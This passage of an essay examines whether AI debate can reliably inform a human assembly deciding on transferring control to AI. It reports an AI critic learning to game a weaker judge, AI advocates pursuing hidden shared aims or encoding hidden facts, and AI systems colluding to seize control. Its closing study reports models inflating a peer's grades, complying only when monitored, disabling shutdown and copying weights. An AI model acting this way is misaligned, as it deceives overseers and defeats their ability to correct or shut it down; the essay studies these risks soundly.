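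*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. In its experiments, one model solved a coding or logic problem, a critic said whether it agreed, and a weaker model judged the solution. In three of the five pairings of stronger and weaker models, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. The critic made no difference in the other two pairings.

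The pairings succeeded when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the unsuccessful pairings, the judge treated the critic's objection as testimony and summarised it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but checking seems just as relevant to people, since a juror who looks up a disputed error rate learns much more than one who only notes that the opponent disputes it.

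In older experiments, Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) had judges answer questions about a story that only the debaters could read. The stories ran to between 5,000 and 8,000 words, and debaters could draw certified quotations from them, according to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, and human judges in Khan and colleagues' experiments reached 88 per cent accuracy, which suggested that debate might let non-experts supervise experts in general. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) then found that when judges could read everything the debaters could, debate did not consistently make them more accurate than answering alone. Some of the early gain had therefore probably come from debaters revealing facts from the hidden text. An assembly could in principle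 read everything its advocates read, but if it had only a month, most of a million-page archive would be hidden from it in practice.

### Tactics that move a verdict

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan et al., 2026) tested whether style can win votes when the evidence stays the same. The debates were about four detective stories with known solutions. Over six turns, one AI debater accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a particular bias and left the other side's unchanged. Each of 369 people judged one debate and earned an extra 50 cents for naming the culprit.

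| Tactic | What it exploits | Shift towards the side using it, in percentage points | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | The weight people give to what they hear first | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | Failure to notice bad reasoning, such as a false dilemma | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | Trust in technical language that adds nothing | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Verbosity | A tendency to take length for quality | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
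| All four together | | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

Only the tactics' combined effect is statistically significant, because the experiment was too small to show that any one tactic works or that one works better than another. The long-winded debaters also gave an extra supporting reason, so a few of their votes may have been deserved. Still, a shift of 8.6 points would turn a 45–55 defeat into a win, and the researchers gave the tactics to debaters accusing innocent suspects as often as to those accusing culprits.

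Liu and colleagues first tried each rewritten debate on six AI models and kept it only if it moved at least one of them in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction. This selection probably makes the tactics look stronger than average, but an advocate preparing for a debate on succession could rehearse the same way, with far more than six simulated jurors.

Of the 88 people who correctly identified the manipulated side, 48 per cent voted for it, compared with 63 per cent of everyone else. But the researchers asked about bias only after the vote, and people who had already rejected a side may have found it easier to call that side biased, so the difference doesn't show that warning judges about the tactics would protect them. Among the 242 participants who explained their decisions, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46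 per cent for those who focused on things like motive. Organisers could give judges a form for listing the evidence behind each claim, although nobody has tested whether this would make judges who focus on things like motive more accurate.

Judges were also right more often when the culprit's accuser spoke first (63 per cent) than when that accuser spoke second (41 per cent). In the earlier experiment with an AI judge, the second speaker had the advantage. The culprit's accuser always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so differences between the stories may partly explain the gap. Until someone resolves the conflict between the two experiments, organisers can't assume they know which speaking position is an advantage.

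### Judge hacking

Judge hacking means winning by exploiting a judge's predictable errors instead of by making a better case. Liu and colleagues told their debaters which tactics to use, but debaters can also learn such tactics in training. Wells and colleagues report an example in *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*. Their set-up was much like DeepMind's, with a solver, a critic and a weaker judge working on mathematics problems. The critic learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotive language, even correct ones. In a version with more turns, it learned to say at first that the solution appeared correct, then condemn it in its final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. As training went on, the judge rejected more and more correct solutions, even though the solver kept improving.

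Wells and colleagues blame the rules, which rewarded the critic only for rejections and gave it the last word. They suggest penalizing baseless criticism or having both sides make their final statements at the same time. They don't know whether these changes would make the procedure sound or only move the problem somewhere less visible.

Extra rounds seem to help when debaters are under pressure to win. Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind found that a weakened judge who also saw the solver's reply could nearly match the accuracy achieved with a stronger judge who didn't. *Debate with self play best of n optimization* reports that more rounds reduced judge hacking where it occurred. Elasky and colleagues found that removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, but their critics had not been trained to win.

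The results also depend on whether the judge can adapt. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* reruns the 2018 experiment in which debaters revealed parts of an image. When the judge stayed fixed, consultancy became less accurate as the agent grew more capable, while debate's accuracy held steady. When the judge trained alongside the agents, the two methods did about equally well. Human jurors are closer to the fixed judge, because they would hear one debate on succession and couldn't learn from their mistakes.

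High average accuracy offers less protection than one might expect. Suppose a judge is right about 95 per cent of claims and consistently wrong about the rest. An advocate arguing for a false conclusion makes forty claims and can focus the debate on any of them. The chance that the judge is wrong about at least one of the forty is 1 − 0.95<sup>40</sup>, or 87 per cent.

If three judges vote, each with 95 per cent accuracy but unrelated blind spots, a claim fools two or more of them only 0.7 per cent of the time, and the chance that the advocate has such a claim available drops to 25 per cent. With seven judges, that chance is below 1 per cent, but it remains at 87 per cent if all seven share the same blind spot. Carro and colleagues report that Voudouris, Witte and Akata make essentially this case for mixed juries on theoretical grounds in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026),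 arguing that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win and that diverse juries may reduce the risk.

### What a jury adds

Voting magnifies whatever tendency the jurors have. If they make their mistakes independently, a majority of them is right with the following probabilities.

| Chance that each juror is right | 3 jurors | 7 jurors | 101 jurors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 per cent | 65 per cent | 71 per cent | 98 per cent |
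| 45 per cent | 43 per cent | 39 per cent | 16 per cent |

A large jury is therefore excellent if the debate has brought the average juror above 50 per cent and terrible if it hasn't.

To estimate the effect of voting in their experiment, Carro and colleagues grouped judges who had read the same debate into 72 panels of three, whose members never met. Majorities were right in 43.1 per cent of panels before the debate and 62.5 per cent after it. When the researchers weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, the figures were 45.8 and 65.3 per cent. The latter was the best result for human judges in any version, but it was better than ordinary voting by just two panels out of 72. Confidence was a useful guide here, since judges who gave at least 75 out of 100 after the debate were right 74 per cent of the time.

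A panel's accuracy depended much more on what its members believed beforehand than on how the researchers counted their votes. In half of the panels, most members began with the true general belief, and a simple majority was right 83 per cent of the time after the debate. In the other half, most members began with the false belief, and the majority was right 42 per cent of the time. Debate improved both groups by about 20 points but still left them about 40 points apart. In a debate on AI succession, whoever picked the jurors could therefore influence the verdict more than either advocate.

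Talking to each other did not measurably improve jurors' accuracy. In the version with group discussion, they were right 63.0 per cent of the time after the debate and 62.2 per cent after a further three to ten minutes of conversation. *Judicial error by groups and individuals*, a study of criminal cases, likewise finds that having more than one judge reduces error but that the judges don't always need to deliberate.

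Discussion may even do harm on a like-minded panel, though the evidence comes from AI judges. Carro and colleagues put these judges on panels where a narrow majority was instructed to believe either the truth or a falsehood. When every member was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority changed their answer more often when they were right than when they were wrong. On panels of three, 25.8 per cent of correct minority judges abandoned their answer, while 17.7 per cent of mistaken ones switched to the correct answer. On panels of seven, the figures were 16.5 and 8.6 per cent.

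Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern. This was clear with seven members, where 11.1 per cent of correct minority judges gave in and 27.8 per cent of mistaken ones were persuaded. Discussion raised these panels' accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent. The mixed panels also had varied personas, so it isn't clear which kind of variety helped. Requiring unanimity on the panels of identical models lowered their accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent. People may behave differently, but organisers could easily guard against the same problem by taking a secret vote before any discussion and not insisting on consensus.

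A bigger jury helps less when its members' errors are more correlated. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, gives a formula for this. If each of K jurors is wrong with probability ε, and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, the variance of the panel's error is ε(1 − ε)[1 + (K − 1)ρ] ÷ K. With ρ at zero, 101 jurors reduce the variance to 1/101 of one juror's. With ρ at 0.5, they reduce it only as much as about two independent jurors would, and with ρ at 0.1, as much as about nine. The best three-model jury in the study scored only slightly higher than the best single model (89.61 per cent against 89.55), because the strongest models mostly made the same mistakes.

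Jurors share errors too, for instance if they are all impressed by jargon. A jury on AI succession should therefore include people who are likely to be wrong in different ways, which might mean mixing occupations and political outlooks as well as ages. Adding AI jurors also adds variety. But when human judges discussed a case with two AI models, their accuracy rose only from 54.3 to 57.1 per cent, which may be due to chance.

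### How far this carries to succession

All of these experiments used questions with known answers. The honest debater could point to a fact, such as the Concorde having flown or a clue in the story. The results therefore apply best to the factual parts of a debate on succession, such as whether officials managed to reverse an AI court's mistaken rulings. They apply less to forecasts, where nobody has the decisive fact yet, and least to values. Carro and colleagues left out subjective questions partly because a change in a judge's opinion would not show that the judgement had improved.

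Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, list biased judgement and contested values as separate obstacles to human supervision of AI. A mixed jury is a remedy for biased judgement. But if jurors disagree about values, there may be no error for a vote to average out, in which case the vote just counts preferences. Weighting those votes by confidence would give extra power to confident jurors regardless of how much they had thought about the other side.

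The debates were also short. Carro and colleagues' judges read about 600 words, and Rahman and colleagues' sessions took around 11 minutes. An assembly could spend months on the question and have its staff check the advocates' claims, which should help. But longer debates leave room for longer and more tangled arguments, and OpenAI's 2019 physics debates were unreliable even when a clever judge spent an hour on them.

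The participants in these studies also had little to lose. Members of an assembly would care far more about the answer than someone hoping to earn 50 cents, and might read more carefully. But they would also have their parties, careers and futures to think about, and these experiments can't show which influence would be stronger. In addition, no one had trained the debaters to beat the people judging them.

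The UK AI Security Institute's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* relies on good human input and limits its main conclusion to low-stakes contexts. The earlier example of a permanent transfer, with a 60 per cent chance of good successors (+100) and a 40 per cent chance of bad ones (−200), shows why the stakes matter. Suppose the assembly followed the verdict of a debate instead of holding an inquiry, and the verdict was right with probability a for either kind of successor. The expected value would be 60a − 80(1 − a), or 140a − 80.

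| Accuracy of the verdict | Taken from | Value of following it |
|---|---|---|
| 57.6 per cent | Single judges, science claims | 0.6 |
| 65.3 per cent | Weighted panels, science claims | 11 |
| 70.1 per cent | Single judges, COVID-19 claims | 18 |

If the verdict is right less than about 57 per cent of the time, the assembly would do better never to transfer control than to follow it. The inquiry in the earlier example was right 90 per cent of the time, so it was worth 41 even after its cost. On these figures, the assembly would gain more from a debate about who should run the inquiry, and how, than from a debate that replaced the inquiry.

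## How opposed advocates can still want the same thing

A debate about who should run the inquiry is useful only if one advocate is willing to argue against AI investigators. Suppose the AI systems that will carry out the inquiry also helped write its tests, and neither advocate mentions this. The judges have watched the two sides attack each other for days, so they may reasonably assume that one side would already have raised such an obvious weakness.

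The silence could have at least three causes. The advocates may have a shared interest in some outcome, whichever of them wins. If each would like AI systems to run the inquiry, for example, each has its own reason to keep quiet and doesn't need to know what the other wants. The advocates may instead be colluding, so that each could gain by raising the weakness but holds back because it expects the other to do the same. Or they may have made a correlated error, both overlooking the weakness because they learned from similar material.

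A shared interest, collusion and a shared oversight can all produce the same transcript, but they respond to different changes. A bigger reward for winning can outweigh a shared interest or tempt a colluder to stop cooperating, but it can't make an advocate mention something it hasn't noticed. Replacing one advocate with a stranger may end collusion, because neither advocate knows what to expect of the other. It doesn't remove a shared interest if the stranger has that interest too.

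Correlated error alone can make two advocates much more likely to miss the same objection. Suppose each has a 20 per cent chance of overlooking it. Both miss it 4 per cent of the time if their oversights are independent, and 12 per cent of the time if the correlation between their oversights is 0.5. If the correlation is 1, both miss it 20 per cent of the time, so the second advocate adds nothing.

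A pair of systems can also appear to have an aim that neither has. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) analyse a common machine learning design in which an "actor" chooses actions that a "critic" will score highly, and the critic tries to predict how much reward each action will bring. Neither part aims at the reward, yet the authors prove that a model of the pair as a single reward-maximising agent describes its behaviour accurately.

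Something similar could happen in a debate on succession. If judges respond well to evidence they can check, and AI auditors keep the tidiest records, both advocates will keep quoting AI auditors. The judges will then come to trust them more, though neither advocate intended this.

### What both advocates might want

An interest that opposed advocates share doesn't have to favour succession. It could be about who investigates, how people treat AI systems, or how the judges feel about the advocates.

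| Possible shared interest | What the advocate for a transfer might say | What the advocate against might say | Likely effect on the judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| More authority for AI in the inquiry | AI auditors found that AI courts make fewer errors | AI auditors found that officials struggle to reverse AI rulings | They let AI systems run the inquiry |
| Recognition of AI interests | AI successors could have lives worth protecting | Putting AI systems to work in the courts could exploit them | They favour protections for AI, whoever governs |
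| Their developer's standing | The company's careful testing makes a transfer safe | The company's careful supervision makes a transfer unnecessary | They go easy on the company |
| The judges' approval | A society this wise can afford to let go | A society this wise should stay in charge | They become surer of what they already thought |

Some of these interests would work against a transfer. Several company leaders have publicly rejected handover, so a model that protects its developer's reputation might argue weakly for a transfer when assigned that side. A model that seeks approval would favor whichever side its audience favors. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, models that could choose their side often switched to match the preferences of the judge described to them. An advocate with an assigned side can't switch, but it can still leave out the arguments its audience would most dislike.

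One advocate could have several of these interests, and they might conflict. For example, an advocate that wants both more authority for AI and the approval of a judge who distrusts AI has to give up some of one to get more of the other. Only tests on actual models can show which of these interests exist and how strong they are.

### Winning and something besides

In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) study a simple mathematical version of a zero-sum debate over a single answer, in which the judge's belief is a number between 0 and 1. They note that one debater will welcome any shift in that number and the other will resist it, unless both are indifferent.

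Researchers warn that without zero-sum rewards, debaters gain an incentive to collaborate: "I won't tell on you if you don't tell on me". This could happen if the organisers reward both debaters when both answers look good, or penalise both when the debate is inconclusive. An assembly might penalise both by accident, for instance by retiring both advocates whenever the judges fail to reach a verdict.

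Even a strictly zero-sum reward covers only what the organisers have chosen to reward. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, allow for other aims by writing an advocate's utility as a sum:

utility = task + λ × latent objective

An advocate's task in a debate is to win. Its latent objective is anything else it pursues through its choice of arguments, and λ is the weight it gives that objective. When λ is zero, the advocate chooses its arguments only to win.

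Holland and colleagues give the example of an advocate who has to show that a bridge is unsafe and would also like people to blame neglected maintenance. Many different selections of evidence would prove the bridge unsafe, so the advocate picks one that also hints at poor maintenance. Every statement is true and the verdict is correct, but the listener also comes to believe that neglected maintenance is to blame, which nobody asked about or disputed.

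They also describe a simpler case, a search with several right answers. Two rows of boxes each contain some marked ones, and a machine must name any marked box. It searches the top row more often when the answer to some unrelated question is yes, and the bottom row more often when it is no. The machine always names a marked box, so it never fails at its task, but anyone who knows this pattern can use its choice of row to guess the unrelated answer with better than even odds.

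Their main results concern a formal version of debate with cross-examination. One debater reports a long series of probabilities. The opponent makes its own estimates and objects when a report is too far from them. Because both work from random samples, the opponent must tolerate small gaps. The first debater can therefore add a tiny amount to every report if some hidden fact is true, and subtract it if the fact is false. Holland and colleagues prove that, with a small enough bias, the debater's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of what accurate reports would give. The information revealed grows with the number of reports and the square of the bias, until the transcript reveals a substantial part of the hidden fact.

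In this protocol, their guarantee covers a bias of at most about 0.04 of a percentage point per report, so a debate of ordinary length could carry almost no information this way. The result matters mainly because it shows that advocates can have a latent objective even when their statements are accurate and the verdict is correct. Advocates who argue in ordinary language probably have much more room, since no opponent can compare the emphasis of a speech with a numerical benchmark, but the proof doesn't extend to that case. The proof is also about revealing information, whereas the worry about succession is that advocates will shift opinions. Holland and colleagues mention that the latent objective could be defined as moving the judge's beliefs towards a chosen target, which would be closer to that worry.

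Training advocates on a zero-sum reward does not by itself remove an aim they already have. If two arguments win equally often and one also serves the aim, the reward does not favor the other. If the argument that serves the aim wins slightly less often, training will tend to discourage it, but perhaps only on subjects that come up in training. For example, a model could take part in many debates about mathematics without ever having to choose between winning and increasing the authority of AI.

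Extra rewards for accuracy have a similar limit. Holland and colleagues point out that an advocate may gain enough from its latent objective to make up for the accuracy reward it loses.

### A contest over two numbers

An invented case shows how a shared interest could affect a debate on succession. A judge's support for succession, v, starts at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The judge's trust in AI systems to run the inquiry, t, also starts at 0.5. The organisers pay the advocate for succession v and its opponent 1 − v, so the two payments always add up to 1. But both advocates also care about t, with the same weight λ:

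- the advocate for succession has a payoff of v + λt
- the advocate against it has a payoff of (1 − v) + λt

These add up to 1 + 2λt. The total rises with t, so the contest is not zero-sum, although the payments are.

Each advocate chooses one of two true arguments to make. A critical argument exposes a failure by AI auditors. The advocate for succession could say that AI auditors missed how few errors the AI courts make and human inspectors discovered it. The opponent could say that human inspectors discovered a series of wrongful rulings that AI auditors had missed. Either argument moves v by 0.10 towards the speaker's side and lowers t by 0.10.

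A flattering argument makes a similar point about the courts but describes something AI auditors did find. It is a little less persuasive, moving v by 0.08, and raises t by 0.05.

An advocate who switches from the critical argument to the flattering one therefore gives up 0.02 of v and gains 0.15 of t. The switch is worthwhile when 0.15λ > 0.02, or when λ is above 0.133. An advocate with that λ would give up only 1.3 points of support on the main question to gain 10 points of trust, so it still puts much more weight on winning than on the inquiry.

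| Arguments used | v | t | Payoffs at λ = 0.2 (for, against) | Payoffs at λ = 0.05 (for, against) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both critical | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.56, 0.56 | 0.515, 0.515 |
| For flattering, against critical | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.57, 0.61 | 0.503, 0.543 |
| For critical, against flattering | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.61, 0.57 | 0.543, 0.503 |
| Both flattering | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.62, 0.62 | 0.53, 0.53 |

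At λ = 0.2, each advocate does better with the flattering argument whatever the other does, so both use it without needing to communicate or to know that the other cares about t. Support for succession ends where it began, and trust in AI investigators rises to 0.60. If the advocates had cared only about winning, both would have used the critical argument and trust would have fallen to 0.30.

The problem would be hard to spot by looking at the debate on succession, because the arguments are true and evenly matched, and swapping the sides gives the same result. More trust might even be justified if AI auditors are good at their work. But the judge's trust would rise whether or not they were, because the advocates choose whether to cite the auditors' successes or failures without regard to which are more common.

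The effect could matter a great deal to the assembly. In the earlier example, waiting for an inquiry was worth 41 when the investigators identified successors with 90 per cent accuracy, and 9 when they passed half of the bad ones. Suppose the assembly lets AI systems run the inquiry whenever t ends above 0.5, and those systems would pass half of the bad successors. A debate that raised t above 0.5 would then reduce the value of waiting by 32 without changing anyone's mind about succession.

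The result is very different if only the advocate for succession cares about trust (t). Its opponent then uses the critical argument, and the judge ends at 0.48 on succession and 0.45 on trust. The advocate for succession loses a little ground on the main question, and trust falls below its starting level.

The threshold also depends on how the organisers reward the advocates. Suppose they give a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, with the advocate for succession winning if v ends above 0.5 and a coin toss settling ties. An advocate who alone switches to the flattering argument goes from an even chance of winning to certain defeat, so it would switch only if λ were above 3.3. But if v had started at 0.8, neither argument could change the winner, and any positive λ would be enough to make it switch. An advocate therefore gives up the least reward by pursuing a latent objective when the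 debate is one-sided, as a debate on succession might be if nearly all of the judges opposed it.

### Advisers biased in the same direction

Economists have studied what a decision-maker can learn from advisers in this position. In cheap talk models, advisers can say anything without penalty but can't prove what they say. Krishna and Morgan use such a model to show that consulting a second expert never helps when both are biased in the same direction. Their experts report one after the other, and the order matters.

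Suppose 30 of a country's 100 courts are suitable for AI judges. The assembly wants to transfer exactly that many. Two advisers know the number, but both would prefer to transfer 50. If they report at the same time, the assembly can follow the lower figure. When one adviser reports 30, the other gains nothing by reporting 50, and reporting 20 would lead the assembly to transfer even fewer courts. So each adviser can do no better than report 30, provided it expects the other to do so.

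*Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini 1999, working version) describes this solution and explains why it is fragile. It fails if the advisers occasionally make honest mistakes. It also fails if they can talk beforehand, because both will say 50 and get exactly what they want. If they report in sequence, they don't even need to talk, because the first can say 50 and the second can repeat it. An assembly that suspects its advocates share an interest therefore has a reason to collect their factual estimates simultaneously, though this provides little protection if the advocates expect each other to exaggerate.

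The assembly has a better chance of learning the truth when a decision has more than one part. In the published version of the same paper, Battaglini (2002) finds that a decision-maker with more than one adviser can then typically learn everything they know, however large the conflict of interest. Suppose the assembly has to settle how many courts to transfer and how quickly. One adviser wants to transfer too many courts but agrees with the assembly about the pace. The other wants to move too fast but agrees about the number. The assembly can ask the first adviser only about the pace and the second only about the number. Neither has a reason to lie, because its answer can't affect the part on which it disagrees with the assembly.

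Few advisers would be matched this well, and each might disagree with the assembly on both number and pace. In that case, the assembly can redefine the questions as mixtures of number and pace so that each adviser is neutral on one of them. In the working version of his paper, Battaglini proves that the advisers can't gain from a secret agreement under this arrangement if their dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance between the outcome and what they want.

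The method requires the advisers' biases to point in different directions, and the assembly must know those directions. If one adviser wants 10 more courts and a start 5 months earlier, and the other wants 20 more courts and a start 10 months earlier, their biases point in the same direction. Both are then neutral on the same mixtures, so the assembly has no neutral adviser to ask about the rest.

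In the contest over v and t, one advocate wants both numbers to rise, and the other wants v to fall and t to rise. An assembly that knew λ could in principle use the difference between these directions. An assembly that wrongly assumed λ was zero would believe that the advocates disagreed about succession and had no stake in who ran the inquiry, so it would take their word on the inquiry. Their agreement would reassure it further, because people sensibly give a lot of weight to a point that both sides of a dispute concede.

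### Lawyers who meet every week

Critics of the criminal courts have long suspected opposing lawyers of something like this. The sociologist Abraham Blumberg argued in *The Practice of Law as Confidence Game* (1967) that American defence lawyers act as double agents. They formally oppose the prosecutor but steer their clients towards guilty pleas, which help the court get through its cases efficiently. His later *Practice of Law as a Con Game* (1996), based on his own years of legal practice in a large city, traces much of the problem to how lawyers set and collect their fees.

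A defence lawyer and a prosecutor may face each other again next week in another case, while this week's defendant may never return. Both lawyers have reasons to keep cases short and relations friendly. *Two Models of the Criminal Justice System* describes everyone involved in administering justice as sharing responsibility for a common goal, "that of processing arrests". It applies this description to both adversarial and inquisitorial systems, so putting the lawyers on opposite sides does not remove their common goal.

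Blumberg's argument relies heavily on one man's experience, and it probably doesn't describe every lawyer. Bennett & Bennett's *Avoiding the Criminal Defense Confidence Game*, written from inside the profession, places most defence lawyers between neglecting their duties and putting the client above everything else. Even a lawyer in the middle of that range might fight hard over the evidence and still avoid a motion that would annoy everyone at the courthouse.

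The lawyers share an interest in how the court works, whatever happens to a particular defendant. Opposed AI advocates could similarly share an interest in AI-run inquiries, which concerns the procedure, and still sincerely disagree about the verdict. The comparison is limited because a guilty plea prevents a trial, so no jury hears what the defence might have said, whereas a debate on succession would go ahead in public. Outsiders could read the transcript and raise whatever the advocates had left out, provided they noticed the omission and people were still willing to listen.

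AI advocates could also have far more experience with each other than any two lawyers have. Two models trained in thousands of debates against each other might learn to avoid certain subjects, as long as doing so didn't make either of them lose many more debates.

### How copies could coordinate without a message

When λ is below 0.133, the shared interest is too weak to change what either advocate does alone. At λ = 0.05, each does better with the critical argument whatever the other does, so both use it and each gets 0.515. Each would have got 0.53 if both had used the flattering argument. This is a prisoner's dilemma, where two parties following their own interests end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The judge benefits because the advocates don't cooperate.

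Two copies of one AI model might be able to coordinate without the agreement and mutual trust that two human lawyers in this position would need. Each copy could reason that its opponent is the same system facing the same problem from the opposite side, and so will probably make the same choice. If so, the realistic outcomes are that both use the critical argument or both use the flattering one, and both advocates prefer the latter.

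How well this works depends on how alike the advocates are. Let q be the chance that the opponent makes the same choice. For an advocate that reasons this way, choosing the flattering argument raises the chance of facing a flattering opponent from 1 − q to q. A flattering opponent is worth 0.02 + 0.15λ more to it than a critical one, because that opponent takes less of v and adds to t. The advocate loses 0.02 − 0.15λ by switching to the flattering argument itself. It will choose the flattering argument when (2q − 1)(0.02 + 0.15λ) is greater than 0.02 − 0.15λ.

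| Chance that the opponent makes the same choice | Both flatter when λ is above |
|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 0.133 |
| 75 per cent | 0.044 |
| 90 per cent | 0.015 |
| 100 per cent | 0 |

At 50 per cent, the opponent's choice is unrelated to the advocate's own, and the threshold is unchanged. With perfect copies, even the slightest shared interest is enough.

Decision theorists disagree about whether such reasoning is sound. On the causal view, an advocate's choice does not influence a copy that is deciding separately, so the advocate should treat the copy's choice as fixed and use the critical argument. On the evidential view, the advocate's choice is good evidence about the copy's, and the advocate should take that into account. The assembly does not need to settle this dispute, because it only needs to know how the advocates actually reason.

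Jørgensen and colleagues similarly note that different ideas of rationality may be especially relevant to AI agents that interact with copies of themselves or can inspect each other's parameters. They show that a group may not behave as a single agent when each member makes its best response to the others, but may do so if the members reason in another way. At λ = 0.05, for example, the advocates are opponents if each makes its best response to the other, but they act as a team if each expects the other to reason as it does.

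However, copies on opposite sides have different instructions and read different drafts, and chance affects what each one writes. An advocate told to attack succession may think about AI auditors differently from one told to defend it. Models from rival companies would usually differ more, although similar training could make them more alike than their owners expect.

### Drexler's reply

In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler (2025) argues that collusion between AI systems is easy in some conditions and hard in others, and that designers can choose the conditions. He therefore thinks some people are mistaken to dismiss any plan to have AI systems check each other because they expect the systems to collude. The argument is reprinted from his 2019 report on advanced AI services.

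Drexler argues that collusion is easier when there are few AI systems, when they have similar histories and aims, and when they can communicate freely. It is also easier when they deal with each other repeatedly, can see what the others do, and all know that these conditions hold. It is harder when the systems know little about the wider situation or when a single defector can ruin the collusion. He adds that good engineering tends to create conditions that hinder collusion anyway, since people who want reliable answers will use several different systems to propose answers and several others to find faults in them.

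A debate between two copies of one model has almost every feature that Drexler thinks makes collusion easy. There are only two advocates, they are very similar, and each reads everything the other says over many rounds. The organisers' one advantage is that collusion by silence fails if either advocate speaks up. Drexler's argument is therefore mainly a reason to use more advocates and more varied ones.

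Variety in AI systems' aims may achieve less than it seems to, because different aims are not necessarily opposed. Suppose two AI systems want entirely different futures, and each thinks it has a 5 per cent chance of getting its way while humans remain in charge. If together they could take control and draw lots for the future, each would have a 50 per cent chance. Both would therefore have a reason to cooperate against us. Drexler could answer that systems with few ways to communicate and little knowledge of their situation would struggle to cooperate even if they wanted to. That seems a fair answer for systems of roughly human ability, but for much more capable ones it depends on the designers having thought of every way the systems might coordinate.

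The contest over v and t raises a different difficulty because, above the threshold, the advocates neither communicate nor make any agreement. Each chooses the flattering argument because it prefers the result. Cutting off communication between them would therefore change nothing, and neither would erasing their memories of earlier debates or hiding their identities from each other.

Adding advocates could make matters worse. Suppose ten advocates, five on each side, make one argument each, and all care enough about t to flatter. Support for succession stays at 0.5, but trust in AI investigators rises from 0.5 to 1. If three of the ten care only about winning and use the critical argument, trust still rises to 0.55. If four do, it falls below 0.5.

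Drexler's design is better suited to exposing a hidden fact than to correcting a steady slant in emphasis. If one advocate defects and tells the judges that the investigators helped to write their own tests, the others can't take the information back. But the judges can easily forget one critical speech among nine flattering ones.

Diversity of aims is the one item on Drexler's list that still helps, but the advocates have to differ about the right thing. Models from two rival companies might compete over the verdict on succession while both companies hoped to sell AI auditors to the government. The organisers could add an advocate whose reward rises as trust in AI investigators falls, so that somebody argues against every increase in t. But judges form many other opinions during a debate, such as opinions about the moral status of AI and the honesty of its developers, and organisers can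 appoint opponents only on the questions they think of.

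## Whether today's AI systems share such an interest

The most direct evidence comes from questioning the models themselves. In *What Futures Do AI Models Want?*, Gundlach (2026) asked models from several companies about AI strategy and the long-term future. The questions covered the spread of digital minds (minds that would run on computers), the trade-off between a risk of extinction and a loss of human control, and whether to race towards advanced AI or pause. Some concerned decisions that the head of an AI lab or a philanthropist might face.

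The models gave similar answers to many of the questions. They were fairly comfortable with futures in which digital minds replace biological humans, in some cases even without the humans' consent. They generally accepted people handing decisions to AI systems if welfare rose enough in return. But they did not side with AI systems on everything. They generally rejected deals with rogue AIs and preferred several centres of power to a world dominated by one AI. Some would recommend pausing AI development even while it was producing extremely fast economic growth.

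The models disagreed about how large the gain in welfare had to be. They disagreed more sharply about human authority, where Anthropic's models stood out, and about how to enforce a pause. Whether these differences would matter in a debate on succession depends on what its supporters promise. Suppose one model would accept the replacement of humanity if welfare at least doubled, and another only if it rose at least fivefold. They would disagree if supporters promised to triple welfare, but both would favour succession if supporters promised a tenfold rise. Supporters usually promise large gains, so two models with quite different standards could easily prefer the same outcome.

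Gundlach calls the evaluation exploratory. It took about two weeks, cost less than $20 to run, and used code that AI models wrote. OpenAI's Astra also helped word the questions. He has not yet tested how consistent the answers are when the scenarios change.

It is also unclear from the answers why the models gave them. A person who accepted Derek Shiller's argument for artificial replacement would answer much the same way without having any stake in the result. The wording of the question probably matters a great deal too. The four models in Opper's AI Roundtable session all rejected a handover, but nobody had promised them a large gain in welfare in exchange.

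A shared interest affects a debate only if the advocates will give up some chance of winning for it. Survey answers are weak evidence that they would, because a model gives up nothing by answering. Better evidence would come from models that sacrifice an assigned task for something else.

### Models that protect other models

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) gave eight models such a choice. In each scenario, one model has a routine job at a fictional company, and doing it properly leads to another model being shut down or deleted. The instructions never ask the first model to protect the second. The scenario only includes information about their past interactions, for instance in a company file.

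| The model's job | What it does to protect the other model |
|---|---|
| Grade the other model's work against a pass mark | Inflates the grade |
| Grade the work, with access to the settings that control shutdown | Switches the shutdown mechanism off |
| Grade the work, sometimes under monitoring and sometimes not | Follows the rules only when it expects monitoring |
| Move or delete files on a server | Copies the other model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to a safe place |

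All eight models protected their peers in some of these ways, at rates of up to 99 per cent. The highest rates involved peers with a record of good cooperation, but models also protected peers they recognised as uncooperative. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, gives figures from an earlier version of the study with seven models. In that version, Google's Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a trusted peer in 99.7 per cent of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights in up to 97 per cent. Other combinations of model and scenario produced much lower rates. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly protected its peers openly, by refusing to do the job, calling the shutdown "unethical" and arguing that the other model deserved an appeal.

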